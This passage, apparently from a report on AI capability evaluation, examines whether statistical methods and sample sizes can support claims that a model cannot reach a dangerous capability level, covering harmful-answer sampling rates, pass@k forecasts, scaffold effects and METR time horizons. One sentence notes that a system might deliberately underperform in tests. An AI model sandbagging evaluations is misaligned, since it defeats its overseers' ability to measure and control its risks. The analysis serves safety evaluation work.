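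Angell and colleagues also had five open-weight models answer 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples. Wording also mattered. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 1.4 × 10⁻³ with the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings.

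The team then tested whether such estimates predict the risk from unseen queries. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and split them at random, 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for a deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a probability of at most τ, the predicted chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The predictions were reliable, but this test was easier than Jones and colleagues' test. The deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, and because the split was over individual rewordings, almost every request would have had versions in both.

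The prediction also uses the observed values directly, without fitting a tail, so it treats the highest evaluation result as a ceiling and assigns zero probability to anything above it. With a random 30/70 split between evaluation and deployment, the worst query has a 70% chance of being in the deployment set. If the deployment set were 100 times as large as the evaluation set, that chance would be 99%.

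The method that Nazeri and colleagues published in July 2026 gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm, and only for one prompt, but it does so without sampling error or assumptions about the tail. In their experiments, each with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, this certain lower bound was never above 1.4 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget gave upper bounds between 4% and 28%, which correspond to only about 11 to 95 complete answers with no harmful one among them. Subtracting the total probability of answers known to be harmless from 100% would give a certain upper bound as well, but a model spreads its probability over so many possible answers that this bound would usually stay close to 100%.

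### Success after many attempts

Other forecasts predict how well a model does when it can try the same problem many times. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, averaged over a benchmark's problems. Evaluators can estimate it directly only for k up to the number of attempts sampled per problem.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, extrapolate further by estimating how success rates vary between problems. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and fit it to the observed successes and failures. They also give most of their attempts to the problems with the fewest successes, because the hardest problems determine how pass@k grows when k is large.

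The forecasts were checked against existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and resistance to harmful requests. Forecasts made from small subsets of these attempts predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 more accurately than earlier methods did. The most common earlier method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

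A beta distribution gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so every problem is eventually solved. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives how fast this happens. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is approximately a constant times

$$k^{-\alpha},$$

where α is smaller if more problems have success rates near zero. With α = 0.1, each tenfold increase in attempts removes about a fifth of the unsolved problems, and this never stops.

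In this setting, a ceiling would mean that the model can never solve some of the problems. The following table compares a benchmark without such problems and one in which they make up 30%, using beta distributions chosen so that both start with the same success rate:

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if none are impossible | Unsolved if 30% are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 75% | 76% |
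| 100 | 60% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 38% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% | 38% |

On a benchmark with 150 problems, the standard error at 100 attempts is about 4 percentage points, so a difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance. A forecast from those data could be accurate at 1,000 attempts and still be badly wrong about whether the model will ever solve the remaining problems.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) presents an earlier version of the method that includes an endpoint, but this endpoint is a limit on the success rate for the easiest problems, while a ceiling claim is about the hardest ones. Kazdan and colleagues found that including this limit did not improve the predictions. Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, they could not measure success rates below about 10⁻⁴.

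The forecasts cover independent attempts by an unchanged model, not attempts that build on earlier failures. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that pass@k neither predicts nor sets an upper bound on what the model could do after further training.

### The best score a search could reach

Machine learning researchers estimate endpoints when they tune hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as the learning rate. They often try random combinations and keep the best, and they want to know how much better the best possible combination would be.

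Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, start from the fact that a smooth function is nearly flat at its peak and falls away roughly with the square of the distance. If d settings matter near the peak, the share of random combinations that score within t of the best possible score is proportional to

$$t^{d/2}.$$

Near its endpoint, a generalized Pareto distribution has the same form, with −1/γ as the power. Ignoring noise, this gives γ = −2/d. The endpoint is therefore easier to find when fewer settings matter. With d = 2, making 100 times as many runs brings the best observed score about 100 times closer to the endpoint. A human lifespan limit at 130 years, with γ of about −0.07, would correspond to a search over about 29 settings, and observing 100 times as many people would close only about a quarter of the gap between the record and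 the limit.

Lourie and colleagues tested the theory on a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier, with 1,024 training runs for each. The predicted form fitted well over the best third to half of the combinations. They used only 48 of the runs to forecast how the search would progress over all 1,024, and got much narrower confidence bands than a method that assumes no form did.

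These endpoint estimates have confidence intervals, but the theory assumes that a best combination of settings exists within the range searched, so it can't be used to test whether there is an endpoint. Scores also vary between runs with the same settings, and the method models this variation as a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. The estimated endpoint is therefore the average score of the best settings, and a single run can exceed it by chance.

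Knowing one model's best score isn't enough to determine a larger model's. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tuned language models with between 4 million and 268 million parameters. They needed to try 256 combinations of settings per model size to estimate accurately how the best result improves with size, and 16 combinations did not give a reliable estimate. Tuning became easier as the models grew, because the number of settings that matter fell towards one. But the team could not consistently model how the settings' effects change with size, and they warn that extrapolating compounds small errors.

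### Which methods could detect a ceiling?

A method can detect a ceiling only if it allows for both a ceiling and no ceiling, as the lifespan test did when it compared a finite endpoint with an exponential tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) is the only study here that leaves γ free. It examines whether the tails of different models' results differ in shape.

Zhou had four language models complete 30,000 prompts each, and a classifier scored how toxic each completion was, from 0 to 1. For Mistral-Nemo, the estimate of γ was +1.21 with a threshold at the 95th percentile, which implies no endpoint. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, it was −1.01, which implies a very close endpoint. That endpoint came from the scoring scale, because many toxic completions had scores just below 1. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no maximum, the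 estimate at the 99th percentile was −0.18.

That estimate still implies an endpoint, and its 95% interval (−0.27 to −0.09) excludes zero. But it is based on only about 300 exceedances, and the standard deviation of each model's estimates across thresholds ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 among the four models. An evaluator who reported only the result at the 99th-percentile threshold could have claimed a ceiling that other thresholds might not support.

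Small samples were even less reliable. In a pilot with 100 exceedances per condition, adding noise to a model's input seemed to change γ by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two models takes at least 1,570 exceedances from each.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Assumption about the end of the tail | Could it detect a ceiling? |
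|---|---|---|
| Lifespan test | Finite endpoint or exponential tail | Yes |
| Zhou | Any value of γ | Yes, with enough exceedances |
| Jones and colleagues | γ = 0 for the scores | No |
| Angell and colleagues | Nothing above the highest observed value | No |
| Nazeri and colleagues | None; gives a certain lower bound | No |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Every problem is solvable | No |
| Lourie and colleagues (2025) | A best average score exists | No, but it estimates where the endpoint is |

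Jones and colleagues collected enough data to test for a ceiling. The top 1% of 100,000 queries gives 1,000 exceedances per topic, and detecting a ceiling 10σ above the threshold takes about 600. Their forecasts used ten exceedances. According to the large-sample formula, a test on ten would detect that ceiling about 5% of the time, which is no higher than its false-alarm rate.

Even if they had found a ceiling, it would have been a limit on how likely any query is to produce a particular behaviour. A claim about a ceiling on capability would still need graded results.

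### A good forecast at 100 times the scale

If an evaluator correctly forecasts the highest result in a sample 100 times as large as the test, how much we learn about a ceiling depends on how precise the forecast was.

Checking a forecast against a larger sample reveals very little when the forecast rests on ten exceedances. If γ is −0.1, the ceiling lies 10σ above the threshold. An evaluator who wrongly fits an exponential tail will, on average, forecast a level 6.3σ above the threshold for the larger sample, when the level that one result on average will exceed is 5.0σ above it. This error of 1.3σ is smaller than the forecast's standard error of about 1.8σ, so a method that ignores the ceiling would often seem to be confirmed.

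A correct forecast is more informative when the sample is larger. If people past 108 face a constant risk of death and survive another 1.4 years on average, then in a group 100 times as large as a sample of 2,419 such people, one person on average would live past 125. If lifespan instead had a limit of 130, with the same average survival, one person on average would live past an age between 120 and 121. The record in a group this large typically varies by about two years, so a record near 125 would be strong evidence against a limit of 130. It would not rule out a limit of 180, under which one person on average would live past about 124.

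A correct forecast from a statistical model without a ceiling can count against nearby ceilings and support a rate claim at the scale where the evaluator checked it. It can never support a ceiling claim, because the same fitted line predicts that the AI system will pass any policy level given enough attempts.

If the highest result falls clearly short of a precise forecast, that is evidence that the tail thins out faster than the forecast assumed. The tail may still have no ceiling, as is the case under a Gompertz hazard.

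## Can more runs make up for weak elicitation or untested tasks?

More runs let us estimate more precisely what a model does under the conditions tested, but they don't show what it would do under different ones. The same is true of lifespans. The pooled test's power of 0.88 against a limit at 130 years applies to people who grew old with the medicine of their time. If a new drug slowed ageing, we couldn't use those 2,419 lifetimes to infer the limit for people who take it, and another 20,000 lifetimes from before the drug wouldn't help.

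A better prompt, a new tool, further training or a larger budget can act on an AI model like such a drug. Runs with the new method form a different population, which may have a different ceiling. A power calculation covers only the population the evaluator sampled.

### How much better elicitation can add

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They gave the models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The average gains, in points, were:

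| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The budget gains are measured from the largest budget in common use, and the submission gains are measured from a model's first answer to its best one. The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added.

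On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, larger budgets alone added almost nothing, but repeated submissions added 14 points. A plateau in one kind of elicitation is therefore weak evidence that elicitation is complete. In many cases there was no plateau. On 71 cybersecurity tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques and describe their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

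Scaffolds also affect scores. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds each. On the harder of two sets of questions, scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but by only 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. That hardly matters for a ceiling claim, because an attacker can change the tools as well as the scaffold. The strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from better scaffolds on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

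Some changes to elicitation add little. The evaluation organisation METR usually tests models with two general-purpose scaffolds, and sceptics suspected that the companies' own coding tools would do much better. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither tool produced a significant improvement, and quadrupling the token budget for Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed the result. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* compared 260 configurations and found a level of single-agent performance above which adding agents is unlikely to improve results. Such findings make large gains from particular changes less likely, but a single method that works is enough to refute a ceiling claim.

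### Elicitation gains in units of headroom

To compare such gains with sampling error, it helps to put both on the same scale. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed coding agents with a model in which the chance of solving a task depends on the agent's ability θ and the task's difficulty b:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b - \theta}}.$$

Both are in logits, the units of log-odds. For tasks far above the agent's ability, each further logit of difficulty divides the chance of success by about 2.7. In an exponential tail, each further σ divides the number of results by the same factor. So one logit is roughly equivalent to one unit of headroom if the tail is close to exponential near the threshold.

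Bulut used public results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. Most models on its leaderboard appear with only one scaffold, so the effects of model and scaffold are hard to separate. In a subset of 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross, the variance in ability was 5.11 between models, 0.85 between scaffolds and 0.31 from particular combinations of the two. The last two apply when the scaffold changes and the model stays the same, so a given model's ability varies across scaffolds with a standard deviation of √(0.85 + 0.31), or about 1.1 logits. The typical sampling error in an estimate of an agent's ability was only 0.14 logits.

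Four times as many tasks would halve the sampling error to 0.07 logits, but the differences between scaffolds would remain. The figure of 1.1 is rough because the subset contains only ten scaffolds, the interval for their share of the variance runs from 2% to 39%, and the variance between combinations includes some noise between runs.

Suppose a model's ceiling is 5σ above the threshold and the policy level is at 6σ. By the earlier formula, an evaluator needs about 2,400 exceedances to rule out that level, and the standard error of the estimated ceiling is then about 0.3σ. If a better scaffold raised every result by one standard deviation, the ceiling would rise to about 6.1σ, and the evaluator's claim would be wrong for that scaffold even though it was correct for the one tested.

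Some measured gains are larger than this. On Humanity's Last Exam, models went from about 24% to 50%, a gain of 1.1 logits, when they could resubmit answers and learn whether each was right. Starace cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33% to 62% on SWE-bench Verified, or 1.2 logits. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71%, a gain of 3.8 logits, with a better scaffold for exploiting software flaws. If tasks differ widely in difficulty, these conversions to logits understate the gain in ability.

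### Counting methods instead of runs

When the choice of method matters this much, an evaluator should count methods instead of runs, so ten thousand runs with three methods give a sample of three. A method here is one combination of scaffold, prompts, tools, training and budget, and all runs with it are repeated measurements of a single observation.

Suppose that methods are random draws from one population. The best of n + 1 methods is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the next method beats all n tried so far is

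$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If none of the n methods reaches the policy level, the formula for straight failures also gives an upper bound on the share of methods that would:

| Methods tried | Chance that the next one is better than all of them | Share that could reach the policy level (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 13 | 7% | 21% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 59 | 2% | 5% |

Current evaluations are near the top of this table. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine agent benchmarks. Each had between 14 and 56 combinations of model and scaffold, but none had more than three scaffolds. That is far too few to fit a tail to the results of different methods, which in the earlier example would require 340 methods above the threshold.

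Hardy and colleagues also calculated how little extra tasks help when there are so few scaffolds. They studied how reliably a benchmark ranks models, which they measure as the share of variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. With $n_a$ scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, this share can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance that arises because scaffolds suit some models better than others. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. By the formula, reaching 0.75 would take about 17 times as many scaffolds, even with unlimited tasks.

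A scaffold's results with other models may not help predict how well it will work with a model it hasn't been paired with. Bulut predicted the scores of runs whose model and scaffold had both appeared before, but never together. The predictions were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, about the same error as using the average of the model's other runs. For example, one company's agent gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. Hardy and colleagues found that scaffolds can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its average score. An evaluator who keeps only the scaffold with the highest average could therefore miss the hardest task the model can complete.

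Methods aren't random draws. An evaluator who picks the best published method benefits from everything its developers tried and rejected, so one well-chosen method may be as informative as many random ones. But methods borrow from each other, so several of them are less informative than the same number of independent draws. New methods also tend to build on the best old ones, so 1/(n + 1) is probably too low for methods invented after the evaluation. The table is most useful for showing how little three or four similar scaffolds can establish.

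### Tasks outside the test

Untested tasks create the same kind of problem. Wu and colleagues consider a model that will work in m different environments, each with its own distribution of tasks. The evaluator wants to know the model's success rate in every environment to within ε. A success rate takes on the order of 1/ε² runs to estimate, and if the environments have nothing in common, results in one are no help with another. The total is therefore on the order of

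$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 100 environments and an accuracy of 5 percentage points, that is about 40,000 runs, ignoring a constant factor. Wu and colleagues prove that choosing each query based on earlier results doesn't avoid the need for this many runs. Asking only for the worst environment doesn't help either. For an inability claim, that would be the environment where the model succeeds most often.

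Overlap between environments makes the test cheaper. The evaluator draws tasks from one common distribution q and reweights the results for each environment, as in importance sampling. The cost depends on how uneven these weights have to be, which Wu and colleagues measure by

$$V = \inf_q \max_i \, \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p_i}{q} - 1\right)^2\right],$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution of tasks in environment i and the evaluator chooses the q that makes V as small as possible. The number of runs is then on the order of

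$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where δ is the accepted risk of error. If 100 environments have no tasks in common, V is 99 and there is no saving. If each environment consists of half the tasks in a common pool, V is at most 1, and the test needs about a fiftieth as many runs.

This works only for tasks that the test distribution can produce. If users bring tasks that never occur in the test, q is zero for those tasks, the weights are infinite, and no number of runs is enough. The results also assume that nobody retrains or modifies the model, so they don't apply to a version that has been trained further.

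Claims about every single task are harder to support. Random tests can easily miss a few exceptions, and Wu and colleagues' proof shows why clever testing doesn't help either. They compare a model that never fails with one that fails only on a block of consecutive tasks at an unknown position. The two models give identical answers until a test hits the block, so earlier results don't show where to look. Knowing that the model is simple wouldn't help, because a very small program can produce such a block.

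The problem can be easy if the evaluator already knows something about the structure of the model's answers. Suppose the evaluator knows that the answers follow some parity rule, meaning that they depend on whether the number of "yes" choices in a certain group is odd or even. Any two parity rules disagree on exactly half of all tasks, so five random tests expose a wrong rule with 97% probability.

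### From certifying success to certifying inability

Wu and colleagues ask whether tests can show that a model always succeeds. Their proof also applies to a ceiling claim, that the model never succeeds, if success and failure are swapped. If the model succeeds only on tasks in the block, black-box testing can't distinguish it from a model that never succeeds.

The swapped result rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible model, but it doesn't imply that real models have isolated successes surrounded by failures. Skills usually carry over to similar tasks, and partial progress on failed tasks can reveal that a model is close to succeeding. The proof excludes both kinds of structure. An evaluator can rely on them but has to argue for them separately, because models with and without isolated successes would produce the same clean test record.

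A model that gets 1,000 of a trillion sums wrong is still very good at arithmetic, but one that can carry out 1,000 of a trillion possible attacks may be dangerous if an attacker happens to want one of those. An attacker who doesn't know which attacks would work faces the same search as the evaluator, with the same poor odds. The risk is greatest when attackers know something about the target or the task that the evaluator doesn't.

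### What evaluations can establish without a margin

Barnett and Thiergart argue against upper bounds because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation could be improved. They note that a model might even learn a missing skill from information supplied during a task. But they think evaluators could in principle assess whether people can misuse an existing model, if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. For example, evaluators may be able to retrain the model for a dangerous task while the public has only monitored access. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and even without a leak they may not match a well-resourced state.

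This exception allows a limited inability claim, which is that a stated group of attackers can't get the model past the policy level. The most those attackers can elicit may be well below the model's true ceiling. Barnett and Thiergart don't extend the exception to AI systems acting on their own, which might use abilities that no human managed to elicit. A system might also deliberately underperform in tests, and more runs would not correct a bias present in all of them.

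*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind such claims. For an existing model, developers would have to show that they had considered every relevant route to harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the arguments, and development would stop if the arguments were inadequate.

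### A margin below the policy level

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template sets out how a developer could argue that a model can't cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. The developer identifies the easiest ways to cause such harm, chooses test tasks that represent the necessary skills and shows that the model falls short on them. A model that can't carry out the easiest attacks is unlikely to manage harder ones.

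To account for the most sophisticated attackers, evaluators using the template should keep improving prompts, tools and training until further efforts bring diminishing returns. Ideally, they would stop only when no known approach would predictably produce a large improvement. Goemans and colleagues accept that this can fail, since others may keep their best methods secret and states may have better training data. They address this by setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that a model somewhat more capable than it appeared in tests is still not dangerous.

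Such a margin can support a claim that the statistics alone can't, because the evaluator only has to show that any remaining gain from better elicitation is probably smaller than the margin, not that elicitation was perfect. Past gains from better elicitation are evidence of how large the remaining gain might be, although they come from other models and earlier methods.

If an evaluator has 340 exceedances and estimates the ceiling at 5σ above the threshold, the 95% upper bound is about 7.5σ. A policy level at 10σ then leaves a margin of 2.5σ for better elicitation. That is twice the gain of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, but less than the 3.8σ that GPT-4 Turbo gained from a new scaffold. If scaffold effects follow a bell curve with Bulut's standard deviation and the evaluator tested an average scaffold, about one new scaffold in 100 would gain at least 2.5σ.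 Among 50 new scaffolds, the chance that at least one would do so is more than one in three.

More runs can widen the margin, but only up to a point. If the true ceiling is 5σ, even unlimited runs would lower the upper bound only to 5σ. With the policy level at 10σ, that would leave a margin of 5σ, which would cover GPT-4 Turbo's gain. If the policy level were at 6σ instead, the margin could never exceed 1σ.

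The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* draws a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It describes inability arguments as good for models with low enough capabilities, but advises that confidence in them should fall as test results approach the threshold. Developers would then also need other arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse. The institute does not propose specific thresholds.

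The margin also has to last as long as people can use the model. A developer that controls access can repeat the evaluation when a better elicitation method appears and withdraw the model if necessary. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, so the margin has to cover any later improvements in elicitation.

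## How do the samples behind published ceiling claims compare?

Prominent evaluations in 2026 used between ten attempts and a few hundred tasks or people, far fewer than a ceiling claim needs. Most evaluators did not claim a ceiling. Some said they could not set an upper limit, and others made a weaker claim about how often people or models succeed. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found several widely cited samples too small even for claims of that weaker kind.

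Developers usually state the policy level in words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. To derive a sample size from this wording, someone must first decide how many such people would have to succeed, and how much more often they would have to succeed with the model than without it.

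### Time horizons without an upper end

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the task length, in human expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the longest horizon in March 2026 at about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because 40 hours falls inside that interval, METR's data were not enough to establish that the model would fail most tasks that take a 40-hour working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, going from 12 to 66 hours would take about nine months.

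The interval is wide mainly because there are few long tasks. The suite had 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and none took longer than 30 hours, according to an analysis by METR (2026). Sixty-six of the tasks were so short that they hardly affected the results for strong models. The original suite had even fewer long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range of lengths that decided the results. By the formula for straight failures, a model that failed all 14 could still succeed on 19% of such tasks.

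METR typically made eight attempts at each task, but the repeats add little information. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If these are the true proportions and the mixed tasks average half successes, at least two-thirds of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks. One task then gives at most as much information as 1.5 independent runs, however often the model attempts it. METR accounts for this in its intervals by resampling whole task families first, then tasks, then attempts.

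The sampling frame is harder to correct for. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 without a rigid rule for selecting tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR (2026) thought it likely that the new tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A confidence interval describes how the estimate would vary with fresh tasks of the same kind, but without a rigid selection rule it is unclear which tasks count as the same kind.

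METR also calculated how the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on reasonable choices in the analysis:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out the 34 public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Cap human task times at 8 hours | roughly 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in human task times | roughly 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |

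The first change lowers the model's horizon even though it improves the model's record. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The drop from removing public tasks comes almost entirely from five research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

All four changes lower the estimate, which would make a ceiling easier to claim, but none of them supplies the missing long tasks.

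Even a precise time horizon would not be a ceiling. METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, the horizon at 80% success was a little over an hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve then falls to 10% at roughly 500 hours and to 1% at roughly 25,000 hours, more than a decade of full-time work. METR does not use the curve that far out, and no task in the suite could test it there. The tail has the same form as that of a generalized Pareto distribution with γ = 1/β, or about 1.7, so the method assumes from the start that there is no ceiling.

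By February 2026, METR (2026) described its task suite as nearly saturated. Understanding AI explains that METR needs tasks a model can do and harder ones it cannot in order to set lower and upper limits on the model's ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it acknowledged that it could not set an upper limit by putting a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

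METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports results on a new suite that includes much longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish some that take a person about a week. The suite also includes tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

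How much we can infer about any one model from that failure depends on how many designs the model produced. Ten independent failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%, and a hundred with a rate of up to 3%. The same applies to a test at the research group Epoch AI. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the group's standard for an employee on the group's own work tasks. Testing six models shows that the failure is common but doesn't add to the sample for any one model.

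### Ten attempts at a cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step network attack called The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps in at least one of its ten attempts, according to *How good is Mythos?*. That success gives a lower bound on the model's ability.

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. A model that succeeds one time in 20 has a 60% chance of failing all ten. So when a new model is the first to complete a task, an earlier model may also have been capable of it.

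Counting completed steps gives graded results, but the count stops at 32, so any ceiling fitted near that number could be caused by the test's own limit. The simulation is also a single task, so an evaluator would need a separate argument to extend a claim about it to other networks.

### Novices in the laboratory

OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post from METR (2026). Test scores like this prompted the largest published trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

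The study included 153 people from around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without guidance in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The main outcome was completing a sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which represents the central steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

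Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. For the AI group alone, the exact upper bound on the completion rate is 11.5%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the power was only about 36% if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them. They calculated these figures after the trial, but used these assumed effects rather than the observed one.

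The same ratio can be calculated here as for the lifespan test. A non-significant result is about 1.5 times as likely if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles the odds (0.95/0.64). If the alternative is that AI triples the odds, the ratio is about 3.5, close to the pooled lifespan test's ratio against a limit at 135 years.

Nine novices completed the sequence, so it would be false to claim that novices can't. Partial progress was more informative than final success about how much AI raises the rate. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored, but these results aren't independent, because the same people took part in many of the steps. A model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks estimated the benefit for a typical task at a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

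The choice of models, participants and tasks limits the claim further. The models dated from mid-2025, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that novices with AI did much better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. The two results are compatible because laboratory work takes more than knowing what to do.

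### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

Some policy thresholds concern a company's whole research effort, such as the one in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI but was not certain. Based on her reading of the findings and the policy, Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed.

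An interval that reaches 3 cannot support a claim that the acceleration is below 2, or even 2.5. Running each benchmark more times would hardly narrow the interval, because the observations here are successive models from one company, and the rate of progress depends on how their scores change over time.

Readers also have little means of checking the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was also hard to check. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

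Anthropic's August report scored how well models could substitute for its own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the score is a share of independent pass-or-fail items, each model would have to attempt about 290 items for the 8-point gap to be statistically significant. Ruling out that the latest model has reached a policy threshold a few points above its score would take a similar number or more.

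### Can a limit on training serve as a ceiling?

A developer might try to avoid these sampling problems by measuring something more precise than task success, such as pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

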